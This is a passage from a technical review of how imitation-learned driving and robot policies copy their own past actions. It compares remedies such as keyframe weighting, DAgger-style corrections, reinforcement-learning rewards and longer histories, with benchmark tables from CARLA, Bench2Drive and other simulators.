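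The table shows the total reward on three of the six robots, all with joint positions as input.

| Training method | Hopper | Walker2D | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning from histories | 293 ± 83 | 592 ± 124 | 820 ± 60 |
| Bottleneck only | 473 ± 129 | 962 ± 189 | 1,260 ± 68 |
| Conditioned adversary only | 683 ± 132 | 929 ± 266 | 1,260 ± 44 |
| Bottleneck and unconditioned adversary | 322 ± 74 | 1,310 ± 333 | 795 ± 398 |
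| Bottleneck and conditioned adversary | 1,086 ± 262 | 1,296 ± 288 | 1,250 ± 42 |
| Expert | 1,780 | 2,428 | 1,336 |

On Walker2D, a two-legged robot, the full method raised the reward from 592 to 1,296. The plain clone kept repeating the same movement with its right knee until it fell, while the new policy walked on both legs. But the bottleneck alone achieved about half of this gain, and the unconditioned adversary did just as well as the conditioned one. The Hopper results are better evidence for conditioning, since the full method scored more than three times as much there as the version with an unconditioned adversary.

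The method worked much less well on images, as Wen and colleagues acknowledged at the time. In their 2021 tests with camera images, it scored 534 on Walker2D, compared with 614 for plain cloning, and 270 on HalfCheetah, compared with 615. In dense CARLA traffic, the adversarial method had a success rate of 35.7 percent, compared with 33.0 percent for plain cloning. Chuang and colleagues found plain cloning slightly ahead, at 34.1 percent to 31.2 percent. They blame the difficulty of adversarial training with such large inputs. Driving data may add to the problem, because the expert's action hardly changes on most frames, and the encoder learns little from those frames about what to remove.

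Seo, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Regularized Behavior Cloning for Blocking the Leakage of Past Action Information*, pursue a similar aim without an adversary. Their past-action leakage regularization adds a penalty to the cloning loss, based on conditional independence. The features should carry no information about the past action beyond what the expert's current action already reveals:

$$e_t\;\perp\;a_{t-1}\;\mid\;a_t$$

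This permits the same useful overlap between successive actions as the conditioned adversary does, but the remaining dependence still has to be measured. Seo and colleagues compared several ways of doing so and chose a kernel-based estimator, which uses the similarities between pairs of examples. They report significantly better results than earlier methods on benchmark datasets. The estimator avoids training two networks against each other, but the policy can still lose information about speed for the reason given above.

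### Predicting the change in action

Chuang and colleagues designed their method, residual action prediction, for images. It uses two networks. A memory module receives the observation history and learns to predict how much the expert's action has just changed:

$$r_t=a_t-a_{t-1}$$

A policy network receives the current frame directly, along with the memory module's internal features $m_t$, and predicts the action itself.

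For the memory module, copying the last action means predicting a change of zero every time, which requires no information about that action. To lower its error further, the module has to detect what makes the expert change its action, such as a light turning green.

The policy network uses features from the memory module, but its errors adjust only the policy network during training. A stop-gradient keeps them from adjusting the memory module. Without it, training could change the memory features until they encoded the last action again.

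The formal aim is for $m_t$ to contain as much information as possible about the current action that the last action does not already provide. This quantity, the conditional mutual information, has a lower bound:

$$I(m_t;a_t\mid a_{t-1})\;\ge\;H(r_t\mid a_{t-1})-H(r_t\mid m_t)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the network, so training can raise the bound by making the change easier to predict from $m_t$.

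Even with this bound, the memory features can still carry information about the last action. Suppose the scene calls for a throttle of 0.6. The change is 0.6 if the car was coasting and zero if the throttle was already at 0.6, so knowing the last action helps to predict the change. Chuang and colleagues accept that their objective cannot guarantee to remove all of this information. In their probe, the error in recovering the last action was 0.0483 from an ordinary policy's features and 0.0750 from the memory features. The memory features clearly contain less of this information, but it is hard to judge how much remains without the error of a predictor that has no features.

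Driving improved more than with the other remedies of this kind. In dense traffic, successes rose from 34.1 to 52.0 per 100 drives. Collisions fell from 30.2 to 25.0 and timeouts from 36.1 to 23.3, whereas dropout had reduced timeouts but increased collisions. In the unfamiliar town, successes in dense traffic rose from 15.3 to 25.7. The share of junctions that the car crossed on a green light rose from 30.6 to 66.3 percent.

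When copies of the current frame replaced the earlier frames, the new policy wrongly switched to stopping in 16.18 percent of cases, compared with 40.88 percent for the ordinary policy. This is the most direct evidence that the new policy copied less.

It is less certain that predicting the change made the difference. The table shows successes per 100 drives in dense traffic for several variations.

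| Version | Successes |
|---|---|
| Full method | 52.0 ± 2.3 |
| Memory module predicts the last action | 47.0 ± 5.1 |
| No stop-gradient | 45.0 ± 5.3 |
| Memory module predicts the current action | 41.3 ± 1.9 |
| Both networks see the history, plain cloning | 23.7 ± 3.1 |

The version whose memory module was trained to predict the last action came within five points of the full method and did far better than the ordinary policy, even though that training encourages the module to store the action. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from the layout, in which the policy network sees only the current frame directly and cannot alter what it receives from the history. The larger network does not explain the gain, since a version with two networks that both received the history did worse than the ordinary policy.

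The memory features also leave out a lot. A controller that used them without the current frame failed every drive. The current frame restores most of what is missing, but not what is visible only in earlier frames. Suppose a pedestrian has stepped behind a van and the expert is already driving slowly. The expert's action is not changing, so training does little to make the memory module keep a record of the pedestrian.

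### A separate branch for ego status

Recent planners usually receive ego status as well as images. AdaptiveAD, the planner in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025), has one branch that builds its bird's-eye view without ego status and another that uses ego status. Each branch produces its own planning features, and a final module combines them according to the scene.

Leaving ego status out of the first branch blurs moving objects, because the network uses the car's own motion to line up successive images. On nuScenes, adding the second branch raised the average error from 0.57 to 0.62 metres. The researchers then trained the first branch to reproduce parts of the second branch's sharper view, which brought the error back down to 0.58 metres and reduced collisions. This training could leak ego status into the first branch. The researchers argue that the leak is negligible because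 the training concentrates on the areas around other road users, but a probe like the one Wen and colleagues used would be better evidence.

In closed loop on Bench2Drive, AdaptiveAD completed 19.23 percent of the 220 routes, about five more than VAD, the planner it builds on, which completed 16.91 percent. When the researchers set the speed input to zero, the rates fell to 5.82 percent for AdaptiveAD and 3.45 percent for VAD. AdaptiveAD still depends heavily on its speed input, as expected, because its final module can use the ego-status branch whenever that lowers the training error.

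A similar success rate is possible without hiding ego status. CausalVAD, which Tang and colleagues built on a smaller version of VAD, targets misleading associations within the scene, such as a habit of slowing at every junction because other cars often brake there. It completed 19.42 percent of the routes, compared with 14.18 percent for the smaller VAD. A gain of a few points on Bench2Drive is therefore weak evidence that a planner copies its past motion less.

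Two planners from August 2026 use history selectively instead of removing it. StableDrive, in *Not All History Helps* (2026), feeds its previous plan into the next one with a weight that depends on the current input. The weight is meant to help when the car brakes, stops or sets off again, because the speed trend in the old plan may no longer fit. *MomADv2* (2026) likewise aims to keep reliable memory and suppress history that conflicts with a changed scene or command. This could preserve information about a hidden pedestrian that a stricter method would lose. But if a network learns the weights from an expert's recordings, the past will look reliable on nearly every frame, and the network will again have to learn when to ignore it from the rare changepoints.

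## Changing the training data, the feedback and the scale

Copying fits a recording well because changepoints are rare in it and the previous action is always the expert's. Without hiding anything from the policy, engineers can change the first condition by giving changepoints more weight in training, or the second by training the policy on what happens when it drives. It is less clear whether larger models and longer histories would make such measures unnecessary.

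### Giving changepoints more weight

In 2021, Wen and colleagues proposed keyframe weighting, which begins by training a copycat on purpose. A small two-layer network predicts each action from the expert's past actions alone, and its squared error is the action prediction error, $\mathrm{APE}_t$, introduced earlier as a sign of changepoints. The driving policy then trains on the same recordings, with each frame weighted by that error:

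$$\min_\theta\sum_t f(\mathrm{APE}_t)\,\bigl(\pi_\theta(\tilde o_t)-a_t\bigr)^2$$

The function $f$ never decreases as the error rises. One version gives a fixed weight $W$ to the frames with the highest errors and a weight of 1 to all others. A smoother version makes the weight proportional to $e^{\tau\,\mathrm{APE}_t}$ within each training batch, where $\tau$ sets how steeply the weight rises with the error. Computing the weights took less than 15 minutes on the largest dataset, and the trained policy needs no extra computation when driving.

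The earlier example of 600 frames with 3 changepoints shows why this should work. Unweighted, the copycat had an error of 0.005 and the policy that watches the road had 0.02, so training preferred the copycat. If each changepoint counts ten times, the total weight is 597 + 30, or 627. The copycat is wrong on all three changepoints, so its error rises to

$$\frac{3\times 10}{627}\approx 0.048$$

The other policy makes its 12 mistakes on ordinary frames, and its error barely changes, at 12/627, or 0.019. In this example, any weight above 4 reverses the preference.

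In dense CARLA traffic, the method worked about as well as could be expected, but it didn't make using past frames clearly worthwhile. The table shows the percentage of successful drives. The last three rows are other ways to weight the frames, which Wen and colleagues tried for comparison.

| Input and weighting | With speed | Without speed |
|---|---|---|
| One frame, unweighted | 42.7 ± 8.7 | 9.2 ± 2.4 |
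| History, unweighted | 33.0 ± 4.2 | 25.7 ± 1.0 |
| History, keyframe weighting | 43.4 ± 0.8 | 36.8 ± 5.8 |
| History, general changepoint detector | 28.7 ± 2.5 | 20.0 ± 1.4 |
| History, more weight on rare actions | 20.3 ± 5.8 | 14.7 ± 1.8 |
| History, more weight on the policy's own errors | 3.0 ± 1.4 | 10.0 ± 2.2 |

When the policies received a speed reading, keyframe weighting made the multi-frame policy perform as well as the single-frame policy. Without a speed reading, the keyframe-weighted policy beat both unweighted policies. The other weightings all did worse than no weighting, so the choice of which frames to weight more heavily matters a great deal. Repeatedly raising the weight of frames the policy got wrong performed very badly, perhaps because many of those errors were on frames that no policy could predict.

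The weighted policies still copied somewhat. Their actions were easier to predict from their own past than the expert's were. By that measure, the weighting closed about a third of the gap to the expert when the policy had a speed reading and about two thirds when it did not.

Wen and colleagues also report that the method has little effect if the weights are too flat, and that the policy neglects ordinary driving if they are too steep. Some of the policies trained with steep weights could not keep to their lane. In the 600-frame example, a weight of 1,000 would give the three changepoints 83 percent of the total weight. Noisy recordings are another risk, although Wen and colleagues did not run into it. If the driver's foot slipped on six frames, the copycat could not predict those slips either, so they would get the same tenfold weight as the three real changepoints and together count for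 twice as much.

Lee tried a version of keyframe weighting on the simulated drone that copied its last command. Training sampled a frame up to ten times as often if repeating the last command would have been wrong there. Replacing the last command with one from another frame still moved the output by 0.88 metres per second, about as much as in the original clone. The drone's expert may have changed its velocity too smoothly for the method. The expert's next command was usually within 0.02 metres per second of the last, and a frame needed a jump of 0.9 to get the full weight. A car's brake pedal signal changes more sharply, but a planner that outputs a smooth path might have the same difficulty.

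### Learning from the policy's own drives

No weighting can add a situation that the recordings lack, such as a car still standing at a light that turned green five seconds ago. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, collects such frames. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in their paper on compounding errors. It works in rounds:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy drive, and store what it observes.
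3. Ask the expert for the correct action at each stored moment.
4. Add these answers to the training data, retrain on everything and return to step 2.

Training thereby moves toward minimising the error in the situations that the policy reaches:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi}}\bigl[\ell\bigl(\pi_\theta(s),\,\pi_{\text{expert}}(s)\bigr)\bigr]$$

In the one-minute drive where the light turns green at frame 301, a copycat is wrong on one of the 600 recorded frames. When the copycat drives, it stays at the light, and the expert's answer for each of the last 300 frames is "throttle". Repeating the previous action is wrong on all 300, because that action is now the policy's own rather than the expert's. Over the two drives, the copycat's error is 301/1,200, or 0.25, while a policy that reads the light has a far lower one.

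The result in CARLA was much weaker than this example suggests. With 120,000 expert answers, the policy with a history completed 35.2 percent of its drives, compared with 33.0 percent for plain cloning and 43.4 percent for keyframe weighting. It drove faster than the policy with keyframe weighting (18.5 kilometres an hour compared with 14.9) but had more collisions (60 per 100 drives compared with 43). The corrections may have got more cars moving without teaching them to brake. They also covered little driving. At ten frames a second, 120,000 answers amount to a little over three hours, compared with 100 hours in the full CARLA100 dataset.

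In experiments with simulated robots, Swamy and colleagues found that DAgger can make a history useful instead of harmful. After enough training, the policies with a history predicted the expert's actions on their own runs better than the policies without one.

DAgger can stop helping after the first round of corrections, as it did with Lee's drone. The drone failed all 180 missions when trained by cloning alone. It completed 21.1 percent of them after one round of corrections, but only 12.8 percent after a second. Four variants trained on three rounds completed between 11.1 and 15.6 percent. The drone's error in the situations it reached stayed near 0.5 metres per second throughout.

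One variant received neither the last command nor the measured velocity, so it could no longer copy either directly. Swapping its image or goal now changed its output by more than 0.4 metres per second, but it matched the expert much less closely and completed no more missions than the others.

The expert's answers may have been part of the problem. The expert had a map of the forest, while the drone had a camera with a 73-degree view. The expert rarely chose a direction that the camera could not see or measure on its own flights, but it did so in 34 percent of frames when the retrained drone was flying. The drone could not learn from its current image why those answers were right.

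### Corrections in current driving models

*RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same mismatch between expert and learner in cars. It starts from SimLingo, the camera-based policy that had the most collisions in the pedestrian-erasing experiment. SimLingo drives in CARLA while a scripted expert with full knowledge of the scene is ready to take over.

In an ordinary version of this set-up, the expert mostly responds to a predicted collision by braking to a stop along the planned path. Zhong and colleagues simulated these responses and found that a fair number would not have prevented the crash. They therefore let the expert also consider swerves, and checked each plan by simulating it a short way ahead. They timed the takeover for the moment when braking can no longer prevent the crash but another manoeuvre still can, so that the policy gets into danger often enough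 to learn from it. They also limited the expert to road users in the policy's field of view.

| Test | Measure | SimLingo | After RoG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive | Routes completed successfully (%) | 67.3 | 73.3 |
| Longest6 v2, long routes | Driving score | 22 | 45 |
| Fail2Drive, familiar situations | Routes completed successfully (%) | 79.3 | 80.3 |
| Fail2Drive, unfamiliar situations | Routes completed successfully (%) | 55.0 | 63.0 |

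The gain was largest on long routes, where an error has more time to compound. The expert drove worse with a limited view, succeeding on 81.8 percent of Bench2Drive routes against 92.3 percent for the usual expert. Yet the policy learned more from the limited expert, and removing the limit lowered the policy's success rate by 2.9 points. Leaving out the corrected moments before each takeover lowered it by 5.6 points, which suggests that learning to avoid danger matters as well as learning to recover from it.

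Zhong and colleagues did not measure copying. In one of their scenes, SimLingo keeps accelerating toward a junction even though a fire engine is already visible crossing it, while the retrained policy brakes and moves left. On blocked roads, SimLingo often holds its speed until it hits the obstacle. Copying could explain this behavior, but so could a lack of similar hazards in the training data.

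In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) retrained a production model, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance software openpilot. Its network takes eight pairs of camera frames, 0.2 seconds apart. In NVIDIA's AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs streets from real recordings and shows them from wherever the car goes, the original model often stalled because its planned speed decayed toward zero as it drove. A car that copied its own falling speed would behave this way, although unfamiliar images might also slow it down.

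Gao and colleagues froze the vision network and trained about 5 percent of the parameters. They let the policy drive, and a program with access to the map supplied a path back to the correct line from each position the policy reached. When the car lagged with nothing in its way, the program also restored a normal speed. The average score over 433 test scenes rose from 0.377 to 0.907, and the number of scenes with a score of zero fell from 247 to 35. Training on human recordings alone left 91 scenes at zero. The whole process took about 36 hours on a single graphics card.

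This is strong evidence for training on the policy's own drives, but mainly for steering and for keeping the car moving. None of the corrections involved slowing down. Gao and colleagues left braking to a hand-written controller that limits speed using the original model's estimate of the vehicle ahead. When they switched off that limit, the number of scenes with a score of zero rose from 35 to 103, and the number of those caused by running into something ahead rose from 15 to 76. It therefore seems that the retrained network itself would often not brake for a slow car.

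Corrections require an expert that can provide them at any moment. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) train this expert instead of writing it by hand. A small network first learns to drive by reinforcement learning, with direct access to the positions of everything around it. It then corrects a camera-based policy in a fast simulator where cars are plain boxes and traffic lights are small spheres. The camera-based policy controls every car in the scene, so the traffic changes as the policy learns. The researchers later adapt only the policy's vision component to real images.

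In the photorealistic simulator HUGSIM, a planner that outputs a single path scored 33.2 out of 100 after this training, compared with 20.7 for the same design trained on human driving. A stronger design, which rates many candidate paths, improved only from 35.7 to 38.5. On the most difficult scenes, it did worse than its human-trained counterpart, scoring 21.6 compared with 32.5.

A model can also learn to recover without an expert. In *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026), a model that predicts vehicles' paths drifts off course by following its own predictions, and is trained to predict the recorded future from there. Training may adjust the earlier prediction to make the next one easier instead of teaching the model to recover. The method also seems better suited to small drifts than to a car stuck at a light. After five seconds, the recorded car may be 40 metres down the road, and no safe action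 would put the stuck car there.

### Rewarding outcomes

Reinforcement learning replaces the expert's answers with a reward $r_t$ at each step, and the policy learns to maximise the expected total:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Bigr]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. The policy generates its own experience, as in DAgger, but no one has to know the correct action. If the policy misses a green light by copying its previous action, imitation on a recording counts only one wrong frame, whereas with a reward for progress the policy gets no reward on every frame until the car moves.

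Zhou and colleagues use such a reward. The progress term is $d-0.1$, kept within fixed limits, where $d$ is how many metres closer to its goal the car got in one step. With steps of a tenth of a second, a car approaching at 5 metres per second earns 0.4 per step, and a stationary one loses 0.1. Reaching the goal earns 10. Other terms penalise leaving the road, abrupt control changes and coming within a metre of another vehicle.

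They added a reinforcement learning component to MTR, the imitation planner from their goal-changing benchmark. The table shows the share of the 9,096 scenarios that had each outcome.

| Training | Reached goal | Collision | Left the road | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.308 | 0.156 | 0.089 | 0.447 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 0.496 | 0.223 | 0.268 | 0.013 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.041 | 0.328 | 0.563 | 0.068 |

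Cars almost never got stuck after the combined training, but more than half of the improvement in that column turned into new failures. Of the 43 percentage points by which "stuck" fell, 19 became completed drives, 18 became cars leaving the road and 7 became collisions. (The combined planner also received the goal, so the reward was not the only change.)

The reward may be partly to blame. The penalty for touching another car is only 1 per step, and no term covers traffic lights, so the policy has an incentive to run red ones. But making the penalties for collisions and leaving the road five times as large did not make the car safer overall. It left the road slightly less often, while collisions rose from 0.230 to 0.273. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their planner does not handle other road users well. The policy trained with reinforcement learning alone also reached few goals, so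 in their experiment the policy needed what it had learned by imitation.

More recent systems also usually combine imitation with reinforcement learning. The planner in *AXE* (2026) first imitates recordings and then drives in AlpaSim, where a collision or leaving the road ends the drive immediately. The car then loses all the reward it could still have earned, so a crash reduces the total far more than one bad step would. However, a stationary car rarely triggers this penalty, so the penalty could not cure the inertia problem without a reward for progress.

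*PerlAD* (2026) comes closest to isolating speed control, where copying does most of its harm. The planner's closed-loop driving score was much lower when it learned speed by imitation than by reinforcement learning, mainly because cars collided or got stuck at the starting point. Earlier studies linked both failures to copying.

These gains do not always require the policy to drive during training. Noguchi and Yamamoto (2025), in *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a camera-only planner by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of simulated drives, while keeping it close to paths derived from expert driving. The planner had substantially fewer collisions and completed more of its routes than planners trained by imitation.

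A policy trained by reinforcement learning can still use its past motion, but it has much less incentive to use it badly because copying at the wrong moment loses reward. That would explain the nuPlan result in which ego status lowered the score of a cloned planner but raised the score of one trained by reinforcement learning.

### Better scores for other reasons

Most of these studies measure how well the car drives, which can improve even if the model's perception does not. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) left six driving models unchanged but smoothed their planned paths. They kept each path's endpoint and adjusted the points before it, so that the path followed on from the car's recent motion and the controller could track it. All six models scored higher. VaVAM, a policy built on a video-generating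 model, rose from 18.1 to 31.0 on HUGSIM.

That gain is as large as the one Rowe and colleagues report for their simpler planner on the same simulator, though the test scenes differ. It came entirely from tidier paths. A new training method that produces smoother plans may therefore score higher even if the policy copies as much as before.

How well a policy drives can also depend on the random seed used in training. *Sequence of Expert* (2025) compared imitation planners with the same design and training data but different seeds. Their errors on recordings were almost identical, but their closed-loop driving differed substantially. A difference between one retrained policy and one original may therefore be due mostly to the seed. Wen and colleagues trained three policies for each method. Gao and colleagues also averaged over three training runs, as did Zhong and colleagues. Lee trained each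 version of the drone policy only once.

### More data and larger models

More recordings of the same kind do little to reduce copying, and Codevilla and colleagues saw inertia increase with more data. A larger model might help more, because it can make fewer errors. To beat the copycat in the 600-frame example, it would have to be wrong on fewer than 3 frames instead of 12. But no model can remove the part of the error that comes from human inconsistency, such as pulling away half a second later on one day than on another.

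More data cannot remove the shortcut in the robot-arm case described earlier, but Guo and colleagues also found that a large general-purpose model can sometimes work without the correcting network. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 99.6 percent of a set of simulated robot-arm tasks with the right prompt and no retraining. A model used this way never trains on an expert's recorded actions for the task, so it has less opportunity to learn the shortcut. It is unclear whether the same approach could control a car in traffic, where decisions cannot wait for a slow model.

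A larger model did not do better in Gao and colleagues' tests. AutoVLA, which builds on a vision-language model, scored 0.185 in AlpaSim, below the unmodified openpilot and far below the retrained one. It had not been trained in the simulator, so the comparison is better evidence about the value of that training than about AutoVLA's design.

*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* provides the most detailed evidence on a large driving model, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5. In the CARLA simulator, the researchers placed a stationary obstacle in the car's lane, 8 to 30 metres ahead, and paired each scene with a version that had the same past motion but no obstacle. In the scenes with an obstacle, 58.1 percent of the model's planned paths ran into it.

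Alpamayo had detected the obstacle. A simple classifier could tell from the model's visual features, with almost no errors, whether one was present. At a distance of 8 metres, most plans braked nearly to a stop, but too late. The model's written reasoning had little effect on its speed. When the researchers turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, the share of written explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4 to 99.0 percent, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

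The fault persisted when Alpamayo drove the car and could replan as it approached the vehicle ahead. In 24 reconstructed real scenes, that vehicle stopped and Alpamayo had to brake to avoid it. Alpamayo slowed by about 2 metres per second compared with the same drive without the stop, but it still hit the vehicle in 13 of the scenes.

Without retraining anything, the researchers then gave the model the obstacle's exact position and used that position to nudge each plan toward stopping in time as the model generated it. Collisions in the same 24 scenes fell from 13 to none, so the model was able to produce a safe plan.

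A larger vision network could hardly make the obstacle much easier to detect in these features, and the part that generates the path could already brake. The connection between the two was too weak, and imitation training does little to strengthen it if the car's past speed already predicts the expert's next move. More examples of hard braking might help, but they are rare because human drivers usually avoid braking hard.

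The same study found a similar weakness in Senna, a model that outputs decisions in words. Senna decided to slow down or stop in 12 percent of cases both with and without a hazard ahead, although its descriptions often mentioned the stopped vehicle. Changing the speed it was given, however, changed how often it braked. All the hazards in these experiments were simulated or edited into reconstructed scenes, and the study does not establish that the weakness has the same cause in each model. The study also predates any comparable test of NVIDIA's newer Alpamayo 2 Super.

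### Longer histories

Work on robot arms suggests that a model can also use its past too little. Torne and colleagues gave diffusion policies a history of 16 steps and found that the policies' actions depended on the previous action 10 to 100 times less strongly than the human demonstrators' actions did. Some of the tasks required memory. In one, a robot arm had to deliver exactly two scoops of material, so it had to keep track of how many it had delivered.

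Their remedy, past-token prediction, is almost the reverse of removing the last action from the policy's features. From the observations of the last $k$ steps, the policy has to output the actions it has already taken as well as the next $h$:

$$\hat a_{t-k:t+h}=\pi_\theta(o_{t-k:t})$$

Torne and colleagues trained robot policies to predict their past actions as well as their future ones, which requires the policies to keep information about what they did. This made the policies' dependence on their previous actions similar to the demonstrators'. To save memory, the researchers first trained the vision network on short histories, stored its features for every frame, and then trained the rest of the policy on long histories. When the robot runs, the policy can also generate several plans and choose the one whose predicted past actions best match what the robot did. Choosing from five plans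 raised success by about 5 percent on three difficult simulated tasks.

On four tasks with real robot arms, policies without a history succeeded 15 percent of the time on average. Policies with a history but without the new training target, past-token prediction, almost never succeeded on three of the four tasks. Policies with both succeeded 70 percent of the time on average. With past-token prediction, longer histories helped, especially on tasks with several stages, although on one simple task the benefit levelled off after four steps.

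Diffusion policies probably differ from older policies because they draw each plan at random from several plausible ones. If demonstrators sometimes pass an object on the left and sometimes on the right, a policy that draws a new plan at each step may keep switching sides. Access to its recent actions helps it keep to one side. An older policy that outputs a single best action doesn't have this problem, and it more often fails by copying its past actions.

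These results do not carry over directly to cars. Alpamayo 1.5 also generates its path from random noise, yet its planned speed follows the car's past motion too closely. The demonstrations may explain this better than the type of model does. A car's speed changes little from moment to moment, and most drivers in the same lane do much the same thing, so a planner has few alternatives to switch between. Forcing such a planner to retain its past actions might just make copying them easier.

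In CARLA, a version of Chuang and colleagues' policy drove much better than an ordinary clone even though its memory module had learned to predict the last action. This hints that such learning need not make a policy drive badly, but the policy's unusual layout may explain the result, and its history was only seven frames long.

Lengthening a car's history from two seconds to thirty adds little that a copycat could use, because the last few frames already reveal the car's latest action. It does add information that a driver needs, such as a cyclist who disappeared behind a lorry ten seconds ago. But a longer history becomes a risk if the car stops by mistake, because thirty seconds of standing still resembles the recordings even less than a few stationary frames do. A policy with a long memory therefore needs training on histories that include its own prolonged mistakes.
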